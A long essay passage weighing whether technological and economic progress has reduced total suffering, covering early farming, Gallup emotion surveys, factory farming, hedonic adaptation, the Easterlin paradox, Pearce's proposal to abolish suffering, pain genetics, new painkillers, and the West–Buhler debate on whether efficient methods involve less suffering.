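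The result is tentative, because the gap narrowed to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers also adjusted for differences in overall ancestry. The genetic predictions rely on data from living people, and may work less well for ancient groups only distantly related to them.

Signs of disease in bones are even harder to interpret. Wood and colleagues (1992) called this problem the osteological paradox. A serious illness marks the skeleton only if the patient survives long enough for the bone to react, so someone who dies of it within a week leaves a skeleton that looks healthy. A cemetery full of damaged bones might therefore belong to a population that was unusually good at surviving illness.

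Hunter-gatherers and farmers both seem to have lost about half their children, so child mortality doesn't settle the dispute. But farming fed many more people. Our World in Data puts population growth between 10,000 BCE and 1700 at 0.04% a year, enough to multiply the population about a hundredfold. If birth rates and child death rates stayed roughly the same, about a hundred times as many children were dying each year in 1700 as in 10,000 BCE. There were also about a hundred times as many people to enjoy life, but total suffering almost certainly rose over the first ten thousand years of agriculture, whatever happened to the average farmer's health.

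Later generations gained from farming because it eventually supported cities, universities and laboratories. Those gains did not help the people who had lived and died in the meantime, just as cheap cloth did not help the slaves who picked the cotton for it.

### What people report feeling

Gallup's survey comes closer to measuring suffering itself. In most countries, its interviewers ask roughly 1,000 people aged 15 or over each year whether they felt worry, stress, sadness, anger or physical pain during a lot of the previous day. Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 results for 140 countries and areas, and the change since 2006.

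| Experience | Share of adults in 2025 | Change since 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | 38% | up 8 points |
| Stress | 36% | up 7 points |
| Physical pain | 33% | up 10 points |
| Sadness | 26% | up 8 points |
| Anger | 23% | up 4 points |

The world's adult population has grown since 2006, so the number of adults who report each of these has risen by more than the share. The trend in positive experiences is better. People smile and laugh about as much as they did, somewhat fewer report enjoyment, and the share who learned or did something interesting has risen by ten percentage points.

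Daly and Macchia (2023), in *Global trends in emotional distress*, analysed the answers of 1.53 million people in 113 countries and scored each person by how many of four feelings (worry, stress, sadness and anger) they reported. The average score rose from 25% of the maximum in 2009 to 31% in 2021. Distress jumped in 2020 but was back on its earlier upward path a year later, so the coronavirus pandemic doesn't explain the rise. Nor does an ageing population, since the increase was largest among people under 35.

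Distress rose most among the disadvantaged. The score went up by 7.3 points in the poorest fifth of each country's population, compared with 4.6 points in the richest fifth. This counts against the idea that distress falls as poverty falls, because the poorest had the most to gain. However, Daly and Macchia weighted every country equally, so China and India, where most of the fall in poverty took place, count for no more than two small countries.

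The survey also asks only whether a feeling lasted for much of the day, not how bad it was, so worry about an exam counts the same as worry about a starving child. Imagine a village where 10 people in 100 are desperate with hunger and the rest are calm. A generation later nobody is hungry, but 30 people worry about rent and school results. The share who report worry has tripled, yet most of us would say that the village suffers less. Something like this may have happened in parts of the world, but we can't tell from Gallup's data.

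Gallup also doesn't interview children under 15, who have gained most from the fall in mortality, or people in institutions such as prisons. Gallup acknowledges in its methodology for *Emotional Wellbeing* that question wording can bias the answers. A word for "stress" may be milder in one language than in another, or become more common over time. The series starts in 2006, so it can't rule out that people felt much worse in 1800.

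The results also don't imply that poverty is harmless. Roser's *Many people feel lonely, especially in poorer countries* uses the same survey to show that 28% of adults in the poorest countries felt lonely for much of the previous day, compared with 16% in the richest, though how much income itself changes happiness is disputed. Gallup's *Tracking the World's Emotional Health* finds more sadness, worry and anger in less peaceful countries, even after adjusting for their wealth. But in the two decades for which we have direct evidence of people's feelings, there is no sign that suffering fell as deprivation did, and this is a serious gap in the optimists' case.

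### How chickens moved indoors

Until about a century ago, farmers had to let chickens outside because the birds need sunlight to make vitamin D, and without it their bones grow soft. Once chemists learned to make vitamin D, farmers could add it to the feed and keep the birds in sheds all year. Antibiotics made the diseases spread by crowding manageable, so farmers could pack the birds more tightly. Ben West cites these two inventions in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* to explain why he once expected the future to be bad. He writes that by 2017 an American chicken had about 67 square inches of space, roughly two-thirds of a sheet of paper. That figure fits caged laying hens better than chickens raised for meat, which live on the floor of large sheds.

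The same inventions that made animal suffering profitable also did people a great deal of good. Vitamin D protects children from rickets. Antibiotics cure pneumonia, and the death rate from pneumonia and similar infections among children under five has fallen by 58% since 2000.

Baumann describes factory farming as a product of economic incentives and technical feasibility. It required only "technological capacity plus indifference", not a wish to harm animals. Rising incomes have added to factory farming because people who leave poverty usually buy more meat.

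According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about nine in ten of them chickens. The Sentience Institute, a research group, estimates that roughly three-quarters of farmed land animals live in factory farms. Fish farms may kill even more animals. Mood and colleagues (2023) estimate that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019.

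Annual slaughter figures can mislead, though, because meat chickens live for only six or seven weeks. West puts the number of land animals killed each year in the United States at about ten billion, or 31 for every American. If each lived for seven weeks, about 1.3 billion would be alive at any one time, which is still four for every American. The smaller number is more relevant to total suffering, which depends on how long animals suffer and how badly.

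### How much the animals count

If these animals suffer much at all, their suffering could outweigh all the changes in human suffering. About 1.5 billion fewer people live in extreme poverty than in 1990. Suppose, as a round number, that crowded sheds held 15 billion more chickens at any one time than they did then. Counting only these two changes, total suffering fell unless a chicken in a shed suffers at least a tenth as much as a person in extreme poverty.

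The research organization Rethink Priorities tried to estimate how intense different animals' experiences can be. Its central estimate for chickens was about a third of the human range, but the uncertainty ran from almost nothing to nearly as much as a person. Many people would put a chicken well below a tenth, because its brain is small and it presumably can't dread next week or grieve over a lost future. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below a tenth.

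Another defence of farming is that the animals' lives may be worth living overall, since a chicken in a warm shed has food and water and is safe from foxes. West thinks the lives of factory-farmed animals are probably not worth living, and there is plenty of evidence of lameness and injury, but nobody has a reliable way to add up a chicken's good and bad hours. Even if these lives are worth living and farming has made the world better, it doesn't follow that farming has reduced suffering, because a chicken whose life is good on balance still suffers at times, and that suffering adds to the total.

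As people turned forests and grasslands into fields and towns, they removed the habitat of many wild animals that would otherwise have starved or been eaten. Baumann mentions that progress may have reduced animal suffering overall for this reason, but he replies that the effect is incidental, so we can infer little from it about what future technology will do. The effect might still matter for the historical total, and since nobody knows whether a typical wild animal's life contains more suffering than a typical farmed animal's, we can't be sure whether that total has risen or fallen.

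The trend in farming may also reverse. The European Union banned barren battery cages in 2012, and Californians voted in 2018 to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, though neither measure helps chickens raised for meat. Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, could require almost no animals. Singapore allowed the first sales in 2020, and the United States followed in 2023. Italy banned cultivated meat that same year, and Florida banned it in 2024. By 2025, companies had sold only tiny amounts.

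If cultivated meat replaces factory-farmed chicken, technology will have ended a form of suffering that it made possible. That would be a reason for hope, but it wouldn't show that progress always reduces total suffering. Early farming is a counterexample even if we ignore animals, because it multiplied the number of children who died while doing little to lower the share who did. The past two centuries support the narrower claim that people greatly reduced human hunger, disease and early death where they had both the technology and institutions that delivered it.

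## Could technology remove suffering at its source?

Even if machines gave everyone free food, housing and medicine, much suffering might remain, because people get used to comfort and compare themselves with their neighbours, and because free goods don't cure grief or depression. If so, technology would have to change people as well as their circumstances to end suffering.

### Getting used to good and bad fortune

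Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of felt happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after circumstances change. In the strongest version, everyone has a largely inborn set point, and good or bad luck moves them away from it only temporarily.

The best-known evidence comes from Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*. They interviewed 22 Illinois state lottery winners, 22 people from the same neighbourhoods who had won nothing, and 29 people recently paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners' rating of their present happiness was 4.00 and their neighbours' was 3.82, a difference that chance could easily explain. The winners also took less pleasure in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

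The paralysed group rated their happiness at only 2.96, well below the other groups, so this study doesn't prove that nothing affects happiness for long, as people often claim. It also compared too few winners and neighbours to prove much about the effect of winning. If answers in each group had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.6 points either way. The true effect of winning could then have been anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of almost 0.8, which is a lot on a five-point scale. No one measured the winners' happiness before they won.

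Later researchers followed the same people for years, before and after major events. The psychologist Richard Lucas found that people get used to marriage within a couple of years and to the death of a spouse in about seven, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*. On average, people don't return to their earlier level of happiness after a divorce, or after losing a job, even once they find a new one. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* adds disability to the events with lasting effects. In *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) conclude that set points themselves can change and that people differ in how far they adapt.

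So people adapt to some changes more fully than to others. Because they don't fully adapt to paralysis or unemployment, a technology that prevents such harms can reduce suffering permanently, even if the pleasure of a new kitchen fades within months.

### Goods that not everyone can have

Reputation is a positional good, and so to some extent is a house, because people value both partly for outranking what others have. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term, and *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) illustrates it with two choices. Most people say they would rather live in a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000 than in a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday while others get six than two weeks while others get one. Housing is therefore more positional than holidays.

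Frank argues that this leads to something like an arms race. Each family works longer to afford a bigger house than its neighbours, the neighbours do the same, and everyone ends up with the same rank and less free time. Families also have reasons other than envy to compete, since in the United States a family that falls behind on housing may have to send its children to a worse school. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001. That is more than twice the increase that Frank says standard theories predict from the growth in the median earner's income.

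More production can't give everyone a positional good such as an above-average house, so there is reason to expect disappointment and status anxiety in a rich society. That scarcity is hardly a reason to expect agony, because most of what people mean by severe suffering has little to do with rank. A patient with kidney stones wants the pain to stop, whether or not the patient in the next bed has it worse.

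### Does growth make countries happier?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people say they are happier than poorer people in the same country, yet average happiness doesn't seem to rise as a country gets richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defends the modern version, which is that richer countries are happier at any given time, but over decades the countries whose economies grow faster do not gain more happiness than others. "Happiness" here means people's overall judgement of their lives, usually how satisfied they say they are. Adaptation could explain the pattern, and so could comparison, because nobody moves ahead of the neighbours when everyone's income doubles.

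Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, replied that earlier researchers had mistaken poor data for the absence of a link between economic growth and happiness. Japan had been the main example, since its economy grew enormously after the war while reported satisfaction stayed flat. When Stevenson and Wolfers had the original questionnaires translated, they found that the wording had changed. Until 1964, the top answer said only that the person was generally satisfied. After that it was "Completely satisfied", which fewer people were willing to choose. In Europe, satisfaction rose along with income in eight of the nine countries with surveys going back to 1973. The United States remained an exception, with no rise in happiness.

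Their evidence from the rest of the world is more mixed. Between rounds of the World Values Survey, a country's happiness and its income per person moved in the same direction in 62 of 89 cases. Life satisfaction and income did so in only 46 of 90, about what chance would produce. In later rounds, a question about household finances came just before the one about satisfaction, and Stevenson and Wolfers suspect that this lowered the answers.

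O'Connor objects that short comparisons reflect recessions and recoveries, which do affect happiness, but reveal little about the long run. Easterlin and O'Connor compared trends of a decade or more in up to 123 countries and found no significant relationship between income growth and happiness, even among less developed countries. In Nigeria, income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while life satisfaction fell.

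The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Stevenson and Wolfers estimate from the European trend that satisfaction rises by about 0.3 standard deviations for each 2.7-fold increase in income. An extra percentage point of growth every year would have that effect in about a century. If a standard deviation is about two points on a ten-point scale, average satisfaction would then be 0.6 points higher. O'Connor reports that Easterlin's side, on its largest estimate, would expect a gain of one point over the same period. O'Connor considers even that too small to matter, while the other side considers a similar effect important. They still disagree on whether the best estimate is near zero, but nobody in this debate has found that growth alone transforms how people judge their lives.

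The size of the gain also depends on who gets the money. *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth* (Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers, 2010) finds that an equal percentage rise in income goes with an equal rise in satisfaction. If that relationship is causal, an extra $100 does as much for someone living on $500 a year as an extra $10,000 does for someone living on $50,000. The paper also finds that people in richer countries are less likely to report having been in pain the day before, which is a closer measure of suffering than satisfaction is.

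All of this assumes that a wellbeing score of 7 means the same thing in 1960 as in 2000. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, doubt it. Surveys often ask people to place themselves between the worst and the best possible life, and as the best possible life improves, the same feelings may earn a lower score. To correct for this, Prati and Senik compare what Americans said about their lives at the time with how later respondents rated the past. After the correction, American wellbeing rises substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, roughly in line with economic growth. They admit that existing data can't separate a shifting scale from true adaptation, so the corrected series is accurate only if the scale shifted. But their example of Ukraine gives reason to take this problem seriously. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023 as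 in 2018, before Russia's full-scale invasion, and it is hard to believe that the war made no difference to how their lives felt.

### Money and the unhappiest people

Lotteries offer a cleaner test, because chance picks the winners. In 2016, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players between five and 22 years after the draws. Just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor, or roughly $230,000. The Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that the big winners were more satisfied with their lives than other players, and that the effect had not faded after more than a decade. This is strong evidence against complete adaptation, and much better evidence than the 1978 study of 22 winners could provide. But the big winners rated their happiness only slightly higher than other players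 did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Money made them more content with their finances but not with their health or their friends. The happiness result is more relevant to suffering than the result on life satisfaction, because suffering is a matter of experience.

In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that emotional wellbeing stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth then found that it keeps rising. This disagreement led Killingsworth and Kahneman to reanalyse Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). The data consist of 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, who were prompted on their phones several times a day to report how they felt at that moment.

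The three researchers ranked people by happiness within each income bracket, rather than looking only at averages. In the middle of the ranking, happiness rises steadily with the logarithm of income. Among the happiest 30%, it rises faster above $100,000. But at the 15th percentile, near the unhappy end, the slope drops from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the unhappiest people on $250,000 feel about as bad as the unhappiest on $100,000. The researchers suggest that money can't do much to relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression.

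The $100,000 threshold is less certain than news coverage made it seem. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took that figure from the older study rather than estimating it. Their method also allowed happiness to jump suddenly at that income. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a straight line fit about as well, and any flattening appeared only above $200,000, where the data included few people.

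Whoever is right about the threshold, income has a small effect on happiness throughout. The median person on $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a scale of 100, than the median person on $15,000. According to Kahneman and Deaton's earlier figures, a fourfold difference in income matters less than a third as much as having a headache. These are correlations among Americans, most of whom had enough to eat, so they don't imply that money does little for the starving. The phone survey also left out anyone too ill to work. Still, the findings suggest that in a rich society, the remaining suffering depends more on what happens in people's bodies and brains than on what they can buy.

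### Pearce's proposal

The British philosopher David Pearce concludes from this that people should use biotechnology to abolish all suffering, in wild and farmed animals as well as in themselves. His argument in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an online manifesto from 1995, has three steps. First, suffering depends on biological processes that evolved because they helped genes to spread. Second, people can learn to alter those processes, initially with drugs and later by editing genes. Third, creatures without suffering could still act sensibly, because differences in wellbeing can motivate them just as well as pain does.

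Few scientists would dispute the first step, at least for humans and other animals, and anaesthetics demonstrate it daily. The second is partly established. In late 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first CRISPR gene-editing treatment, for inherited blood disorders caused by faults in a single gene. Depression is more complicated. Geneticists have linked it to hundreds of variants, each with a tiny effect, and many of them probably influence other traits too. Scientists can edit DNA, but they are far from knowing which edits would make someone cheerful without damaging their other traits.

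The third step answers an obvious worry, that permanently happy people would sit still and starve. Pearce isn't proposing uniform bliss, as in experiments where rats with electrodes in their brains press a lever for stimulation again and again. He wants people to keep their ups and downs but have all of them above zero. Suppose that leaving a hand on a hot stove feels like −8 and pulling it away feels like 0. Add 10 to everything, and the options become 2 and 10. Pulling away is still better by 8. In general, if u(a) and u(b) are the felt values of two options and c is any constant, then

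u(a) + c > u(b) + c exactly when u(a) > u(b),

so raising the whole scale changes no choice between options that someone compares.

Pain helps people rank options, but it also interrupts people who weren't comparing anything, and it is hard to ignore. The surgeon Paul Brand learned this while treating leprosy patients whose damaged nerves no longer felt pain. His team built gloves and socks with pressure sensors that set off a buzzer or a light, but patients ignored the warnings when they were busy. The team then had the sensors deliver an electric shock to the armpit, where patients could still feel it, but patients switched the system off whenever they wanted to do something that would trigger it. Brand concluded that a warning has to hurt, and that the patient must not be able to turn it off.

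Pearce could reply that a person can unplug a buzzer because it is an add-on, but could not unplug a drop from 10 to 2 because it would be part of how they feel. That may be right, but nobody has built such a creature. The third step therefore shows that life without suffering is coherent, but leaves open whether a brain could work that way.

### A woman who feels little pain

The nearest thing to a test is the case of Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher. In her mid-sixties she had a hand operation that most patients find very painful, and she needed almost no painkillers afterwards. Her anaesthetist referred her to geneticists, and Habib and colleagues (2019) described her in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*. Cameron had gone through childbirth, cuts and broken bones with little or no pain. She had the lowest possible score on a standard anxiety questionnaire and said she never panicked.

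Two genetic differences seem to be responsible. An enzyme called FAAH breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a fairly common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active. She also lacks a small piece of DNA in a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT, which helps keep FAAH switched on. As a result, she has unusually high levels of anandamide in her blood.

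Cameron worked, married and raised two children, which counts against the idea that people need ordinary amounts of pain and fear to function. But she has often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her flesh, and doctors found one of her hips badly worn before it troubled her. She is also forgetful, which may be another effect of the anandamide. She is only one person, and her case came to light because she was well enough to surprise her doctors. If others with the same mutations had died young in accidents, geneticists might never have heard of them.

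Drug companies had tried to get a similar effect by blocking FAAH, with poor results. One such drug, tested by Pfizer on people with arthritis of the knee, suppressed more than 96% of the enzyme's activity but relieved pain no better than a placebo. In 2016, a different FAAH blocker, made by the Portuguese company Bial, killed one healthy volunteer in a French trial and put five others in hospital, several of them with brain damage. Later laboratory work suggested that this drug also affected other enzymes, so the death and injuries may be weak evidence about the risks of blocking FAAH itself. A pill that blocks one enzyme in an adult also only roughly imitates Cameron's condition, because she has had her mutations since conception and they affect many genes. In cells from her skin, Mikaeili and colleagues (2023) found 797 genes more active than usual and 348 less active, as they reported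 in the journal *Brain*.

### What pain is for

People who cannot feel pain show what can go wrong without it. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox et al., 2006) describes six children with this condition from three families in northern Pakistan. The researchers had also heard of a boy with the condition who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off a roof, before they could examine him. All six children had injured their lips or tongue by biting them, and most had broken bones without noticing. They could feel touch, warmth and pressure, but they lacked a working version of Nav1.7, a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves need in order to fire.

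These children are a serious objection to eliminating pain, but a weaker one to reducing it. Much pain protects nobody. Patients with advanced cancer can't use their pain to prevent harm, and nerve pain comes from a fault in the system that signals injury. It may even be possible to keep the information pain provides and remove most of the suffering, since patients on morphine sometimes say that they still feel the pain but it no longer bothers them. Michael Brady defines suffering as requiring a desire for the feeling to stop, so by his definition these patients are in pain but hardly suffer.

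### Suzetrigine

The Pakistani families led drug companies to look harder at sodium channels. The first new painkiller to come out of that search, suzetrigine, from the American company Vertex, blocks a related channel called Nav1.8, which is found mainly in pain-sensing nerves outside the brain. Unlike opioids, the drug doesn't act on the brain's reward system, so doctors don't expect it to be addictive. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in January 2025, under the name Journavx, for moderate to severe acute pain in adults.

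Bertoch and colleagues (2025) reported the two main trials of suzetrigine in *Anesthesiology*. One enrolled 1,118 people after a tummy tuck, and the other enrolled 1,073 after bunion removal. Each patient received suzetrigine, a placebo, or an opioid combined with paracetamol, and rated their pain from 0 to 10 over the next 48 hours. The researchers added up each patient's pain relief over that time. On average, the total was higher with suzetrigine than with the placebo, by 48.4 points after tummy tucks and 29.3 after bunion surgery. Averaged over the 48 hours, the difference was about 1 point on the pain scale after tummy tucks and 0.6 after bunion surgery. Suzetrigine did not relieve pain better than the opioid combination in either trial, and after bunion surgery the opioid combination worked better.

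Results for long-lasting pain have been weaker. In a smaller trial on sciatica, patients who took suzetrigine for 12 weeks improved by 2.02 points, and those on a placebo improved by 1.98. Vertex went on to larger trials in people with nerve pain from diabetes. In early 2026 those trials were still under way, and the approval covered only acute pain. A safer alternative to opioids after surgery is a real gain, but a very modest one compared with abolishing suffering, and the drug does nothing for grief or despair.

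### Amodei's compressed century

AI might make progress much faster. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into five to ten. He expected it to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and cure most mental illness. He also thought it could improve ordinary people's everyday experience, which brings him close to Pearce.

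No result in 2026 could confirm or refute Amodei's forecast, because its five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. He used that term for systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working in millions of copies, and thought they might arrive as early as 2026. Even then, the period would end between 2031 and 2036.

Scientists identified suzetrigine's target, Nav1.8, in 1996, and the drug reached patients 29 years later. The tenfold compression Amodei has in mind would cut that to about three years. AI can shorten the search for a molecule, but patients still have to take the drug, and researchers have to wait for the results. Amodei acknowledges this, but replies that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so it takes thousands of patients to detect the benefit. He argues that a much better drug could be tested faster.

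That answer works better for benefits than for delayed harms. Two days were enough to measure relief after bunion surgery. But if an edited gene made children cheerful but careless with money, or prone to dementia at 60, no amount of intelligence could reveal this with certainty before they grew up, unless researchers could simulate a human life accurately enough to trust the result. Editing embryos would raise the stakes further, because the children can't consent and would pass the changes on. Gradual, reversible treatments for adults who ask for them are much easier to defend and could still relieve much of the worst suffering.

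### Feeling better when things are bad

Some critics would object even to a perfectly safe treatment because they think feelings should fit the facts. A father who felt fine at his daughter's funeral would seem to have lost something, perhaps part of his love for her. Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, in which a machine gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, persuades many readers that they want more from life than pleasant feelings. But someone with a higher baseline mood still lives in the real world, and can have a real daughter and know that she is dead. Some people with depression say they feel like themselves only when their medication works. The objection is strongest against removing grief entirely, and very weak against treating a parent who still can't get out of bed five years after a child's death.

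Unequal access is a more practical problem, and the history of morphine suggests how severe it could be. Doctors have used morphine for two centuries, and it costs very little to make. Yet a *Lancet* commission led by Felicia Knaul (2017) found that of the almost 300 tonnes of morphine and similar opioids distributed worldwide each year, low-income countries received about 0.1 tonnes. The commission estimated that meeting the world's unmet medical need for these drugs would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices then available. Strict drug laws, fear of addiction and a shortage of trained staff were bigger barriers to pain relief than price. Suzetrigine went on sale in the United States at $15.50 a pill, and the first CRISPR treatment at $2.2 million a patient. Those prices may fall, but people could still lack access for the same reasons they lack morphine.

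Even a treatment that reached everyone could serve the wrong people. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a government keeps its citizens docile with a pleasant drug called soma. A mining company in *The Expanse* could likewise give the Belters a pill that made thin air and 16-hour shifts feel tolerable, which would be cheaper than providing better air. The Belters would suffer less, which is an improvement if only suffering counts. But they would also have less reason to strike, and they would keep dying from the damage the air did to their lungs.

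The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that people who have been poor or oppressed all their lives may adapt by learning to be content with very little, and that their contentment doesn't justify leaving them as they are. The same holds for contentment from a pill. But this isn't a reason to withhold relief to keep people angry. Nobody refuses anaesthetic to a worker with a crushed hand because the pain might lead to safer machinery. What matters is whether the worker or the employer chose the treatment, and whether someone still repairs the machine.

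## Do more efficient methods involve less suffering?

One of the main arguments that progress reduces suffering by default began with a lunch in late 2014. Ben West expected the future to be bad, largely because of factory farming, until an acquaintance who prefers to stay anonymous changed his mind. West published the reasoning in 2017 as *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*. It has eight steps:

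1. People are usually lazy, not cruel.
2. So suffering will continue only where it saves people effort.
3. The most efficient ways of solving problems don't seem to involve suffering.
4. So as technology improves, people will move to methods without it.
5. People will also make a small effort to reduce suffering.
6. Technology makes the necessary effort smaller.
7. So there will be less suffering in the future.
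8. So the future will be good.

The first four steps are about efficiency, and the next two are about how much people must give up to be compassionate. Either group could be right even if the other were wrong.

The last step is the weakest. When a reader asked how it followed, West said he had assumed that a world that keeps improving must eventually become good. But improvement can level off. If a patient's pain starts at 8 and each day falls half the remaining distance to 5, the patient gets better every day but the pain never drops below 5. Another reader noted that if unfeeling machines replace creatures that can feel, happiness disappears along with suffering.

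### Horses, slaves and cotton

Draught animals are West's clearest case. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Farmers bought tractors and trucks because the machines did more work, not to spare the animals, but as a result far fewer animals spent their lives hauling loads under a whip.

West expects the same of meat and slavery. People who eat chicken want the taste, and would get it just as well from meat that was never part of an animal. Slave owners wanted labour, and the people they forced to do it were unavoidably conscious, but a robot could plough a field or harvest cocoa without feeling anything.

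West adds that slavery arguably ended in the United States because industry let much of the country grow rich without it. The history of cotton suggests the opposite. The cotton gin, invented in 1793, removed the seeds from cotton so quickly that planters wanted many more people to grow and pick it. The number of slaves in the country rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Cotton-picking machines came into wide use only in the 1950s, about ninety years after abolition. A machine reduces forced labour if it does the work that people are being forced to do, but one that speeds up the next stage of production can make their labour more valuable and their owners more determined to keep them.

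One of West's readers also thought that West had cause and effect backwards. In this reader's view, abolitionists fought slavery because they thought it was wrong, and people who cared about animals started the work on cultivated meat. That is still a reason for hope, but not for expecting less suffering by default, because it depends on people acting on their conscience.

### Buhler's objection

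Jim Buhler, who writes about risks of future suffering, makes the most direct case against expecting more efficient methods to involve less suffering in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering* (2023). He accepts that efficient methods have tended to involve less suffering so far, but calls this a lucky coincidence. Tractors replaced horses because horses tire, fall ill and can pull only so much, not because they suffered.

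A lazy farmer would replace a horse that tired after eight hours with a tractor, even if the horse had no feelings. The same farmer would buy a tractor that felt pain whenever its engine ran, if it ploughed ten times as much as a horse. In the past, the workers who could suffer also had weak bodies, so replacing them for their weakness removed the suffering too. If future workers can suffer but don't have this weakness, efficiency will give nobody a reason to replace them.

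Vasco Grilo, commenting on the essay, suggested that suffering limits output, because animals in severe pain get injured or die, and past some point a farmer loses money by treating them worse. Buhler answered that the limit comes from the animal's physical needs. A hen with the same body and no feelings would need the same food and space. Grilo agreed. The distinction matters for software, which might suffer without being damaged. Pain in animals usually accompanies damage, so a farmer who protects the body also prevents some of the pain.

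Buhler's account leaves out that suffering was sometimes useful to owners, which favours West. Drivers whipped mules, and overseers whipped slaves, because fear of pain made them work. Tractors work without such threats, so they removed this reason to inflict pain.

### Sorting lists

West replied that Buhler had not debunked the argument, and gave the example of quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. It picks one item, moves everything smaller to one side and everything larger to the other, and then does the same to each side. West called it provably the most efficient method and was fairly confident that it doesn't suffer. He thought an algorithm that suffered while sorting would be slower.

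Mathematicians have proved a minimum number of comparisons for every sorting method that works by comparing pairs of items. This serves West's purpose better than quicksort, which isn't provably the best method. Eight names can stand in 40,320 orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so 15 comparisons can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 orders, and any such method will sometimes need at least 16. This minimum counts only comparisons. If suffering takes computation of its own, a sorting program that suffered would be doing work that sorting doesn't require.

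West didn't know whether this holds for more complicated tasks, but said he would be surprised if Buhler were more than 90% confident that it doesn't. Buhler was sympathetic, but replied that the example shows only that suffering is an inefficient way to motivate an algorithm. People might have other reasons to want beings that suffer, such as using them in scientific experiments. For example, a company testing painkillers on simulated patients might need them to feel pain.

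Wei Dai gives a more ordinary example in a comment under West's original post. Someone wants to play a character in a realistic historical or fantasy world, and the easiest way to make the other characters convincing is to give them minds. If bandits then burn down a village, the villagers really suffer, though the player only wanted a good story. Whether this would happen depends on whether a program can behave exactly like a terrified villager with less computation than it takes to be one. Human actors can portray terror without feeling it, which is mildly encouraging, but they use a whole conscious brain to do so.

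### A sad paperclip machine

Six years after the original post, West wrote that he had become more worried that bad experiences might be useful. His example was a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He suggested that the most efficient one might be "really sad about the lack of paperclips". Buhler didn't find this example convincing.

David Pearce's idea of raising every feeling by the same amount suggests one reason to doubt that more efficient methods involve less suffering. But adding the same amount to every feeling or score leaves choices unchanged only if the options take equally long. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point per step. It scores −10 if it gets out in 10 steps and −50 if it takes 50, so it learns to hurry. If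 the programmers add 2 points to every step to avoid negative scores, 10 steps earn 10 points and 50 steps earn 50, so the robot learns to wander.

The programmers could instead offer 100 points at the exit and shrink the prize by 1% with each step. The quick route then earns about 90 points and the slow one about 60, so the robot takes the quick route without receiving a negative score. Negative scores can therefore be convenient but unnecessary. But nobody knows whether a negative score is anything like pain, or whether a small positive one might feel like disappointment.

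### Cheaper compassion

Buhler tentatively accepts the other half of West's argument, that technology makes it cheaper to avoid causing suffering, but calls it "pretty weak on its own". Suppose shoppers will pay at most 5% more for eggs from well-treated hens. They buy other eggs while the difference is 50%, but switch if it falls to 3%, even though they care no more about hens than before. The argument therefore holds even if the cruel method remains slightly more efficient.

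Another of Buhler's readers suggested that technology also eases competition for resources, which lets people care about outsiders without endangering themselves. The reader therefore expected less concern for digital suffering where competition is fierce, as in an AI arms race or the early settlement of space.

Technology can also make cruelty cheaper. If everyone becomes so rich that the price of both kinds of eggs stops mattering, some people may choose the traditional product out of habit, religion or politics. West himself imagined opponents of genetically modified food turning against cultivated meat, which Italy and Florida have since banned. The forum post *the future will be weirder than that*, however, argues that if transformative AI arrives, the world will change too radically for factory farming to plausibly survive. Lizka and West (2025) were more cautious in *A shallow review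 of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*. After about two days' work, they tentatively concluded that animal welfare groups don't yet need to radically change what they do.

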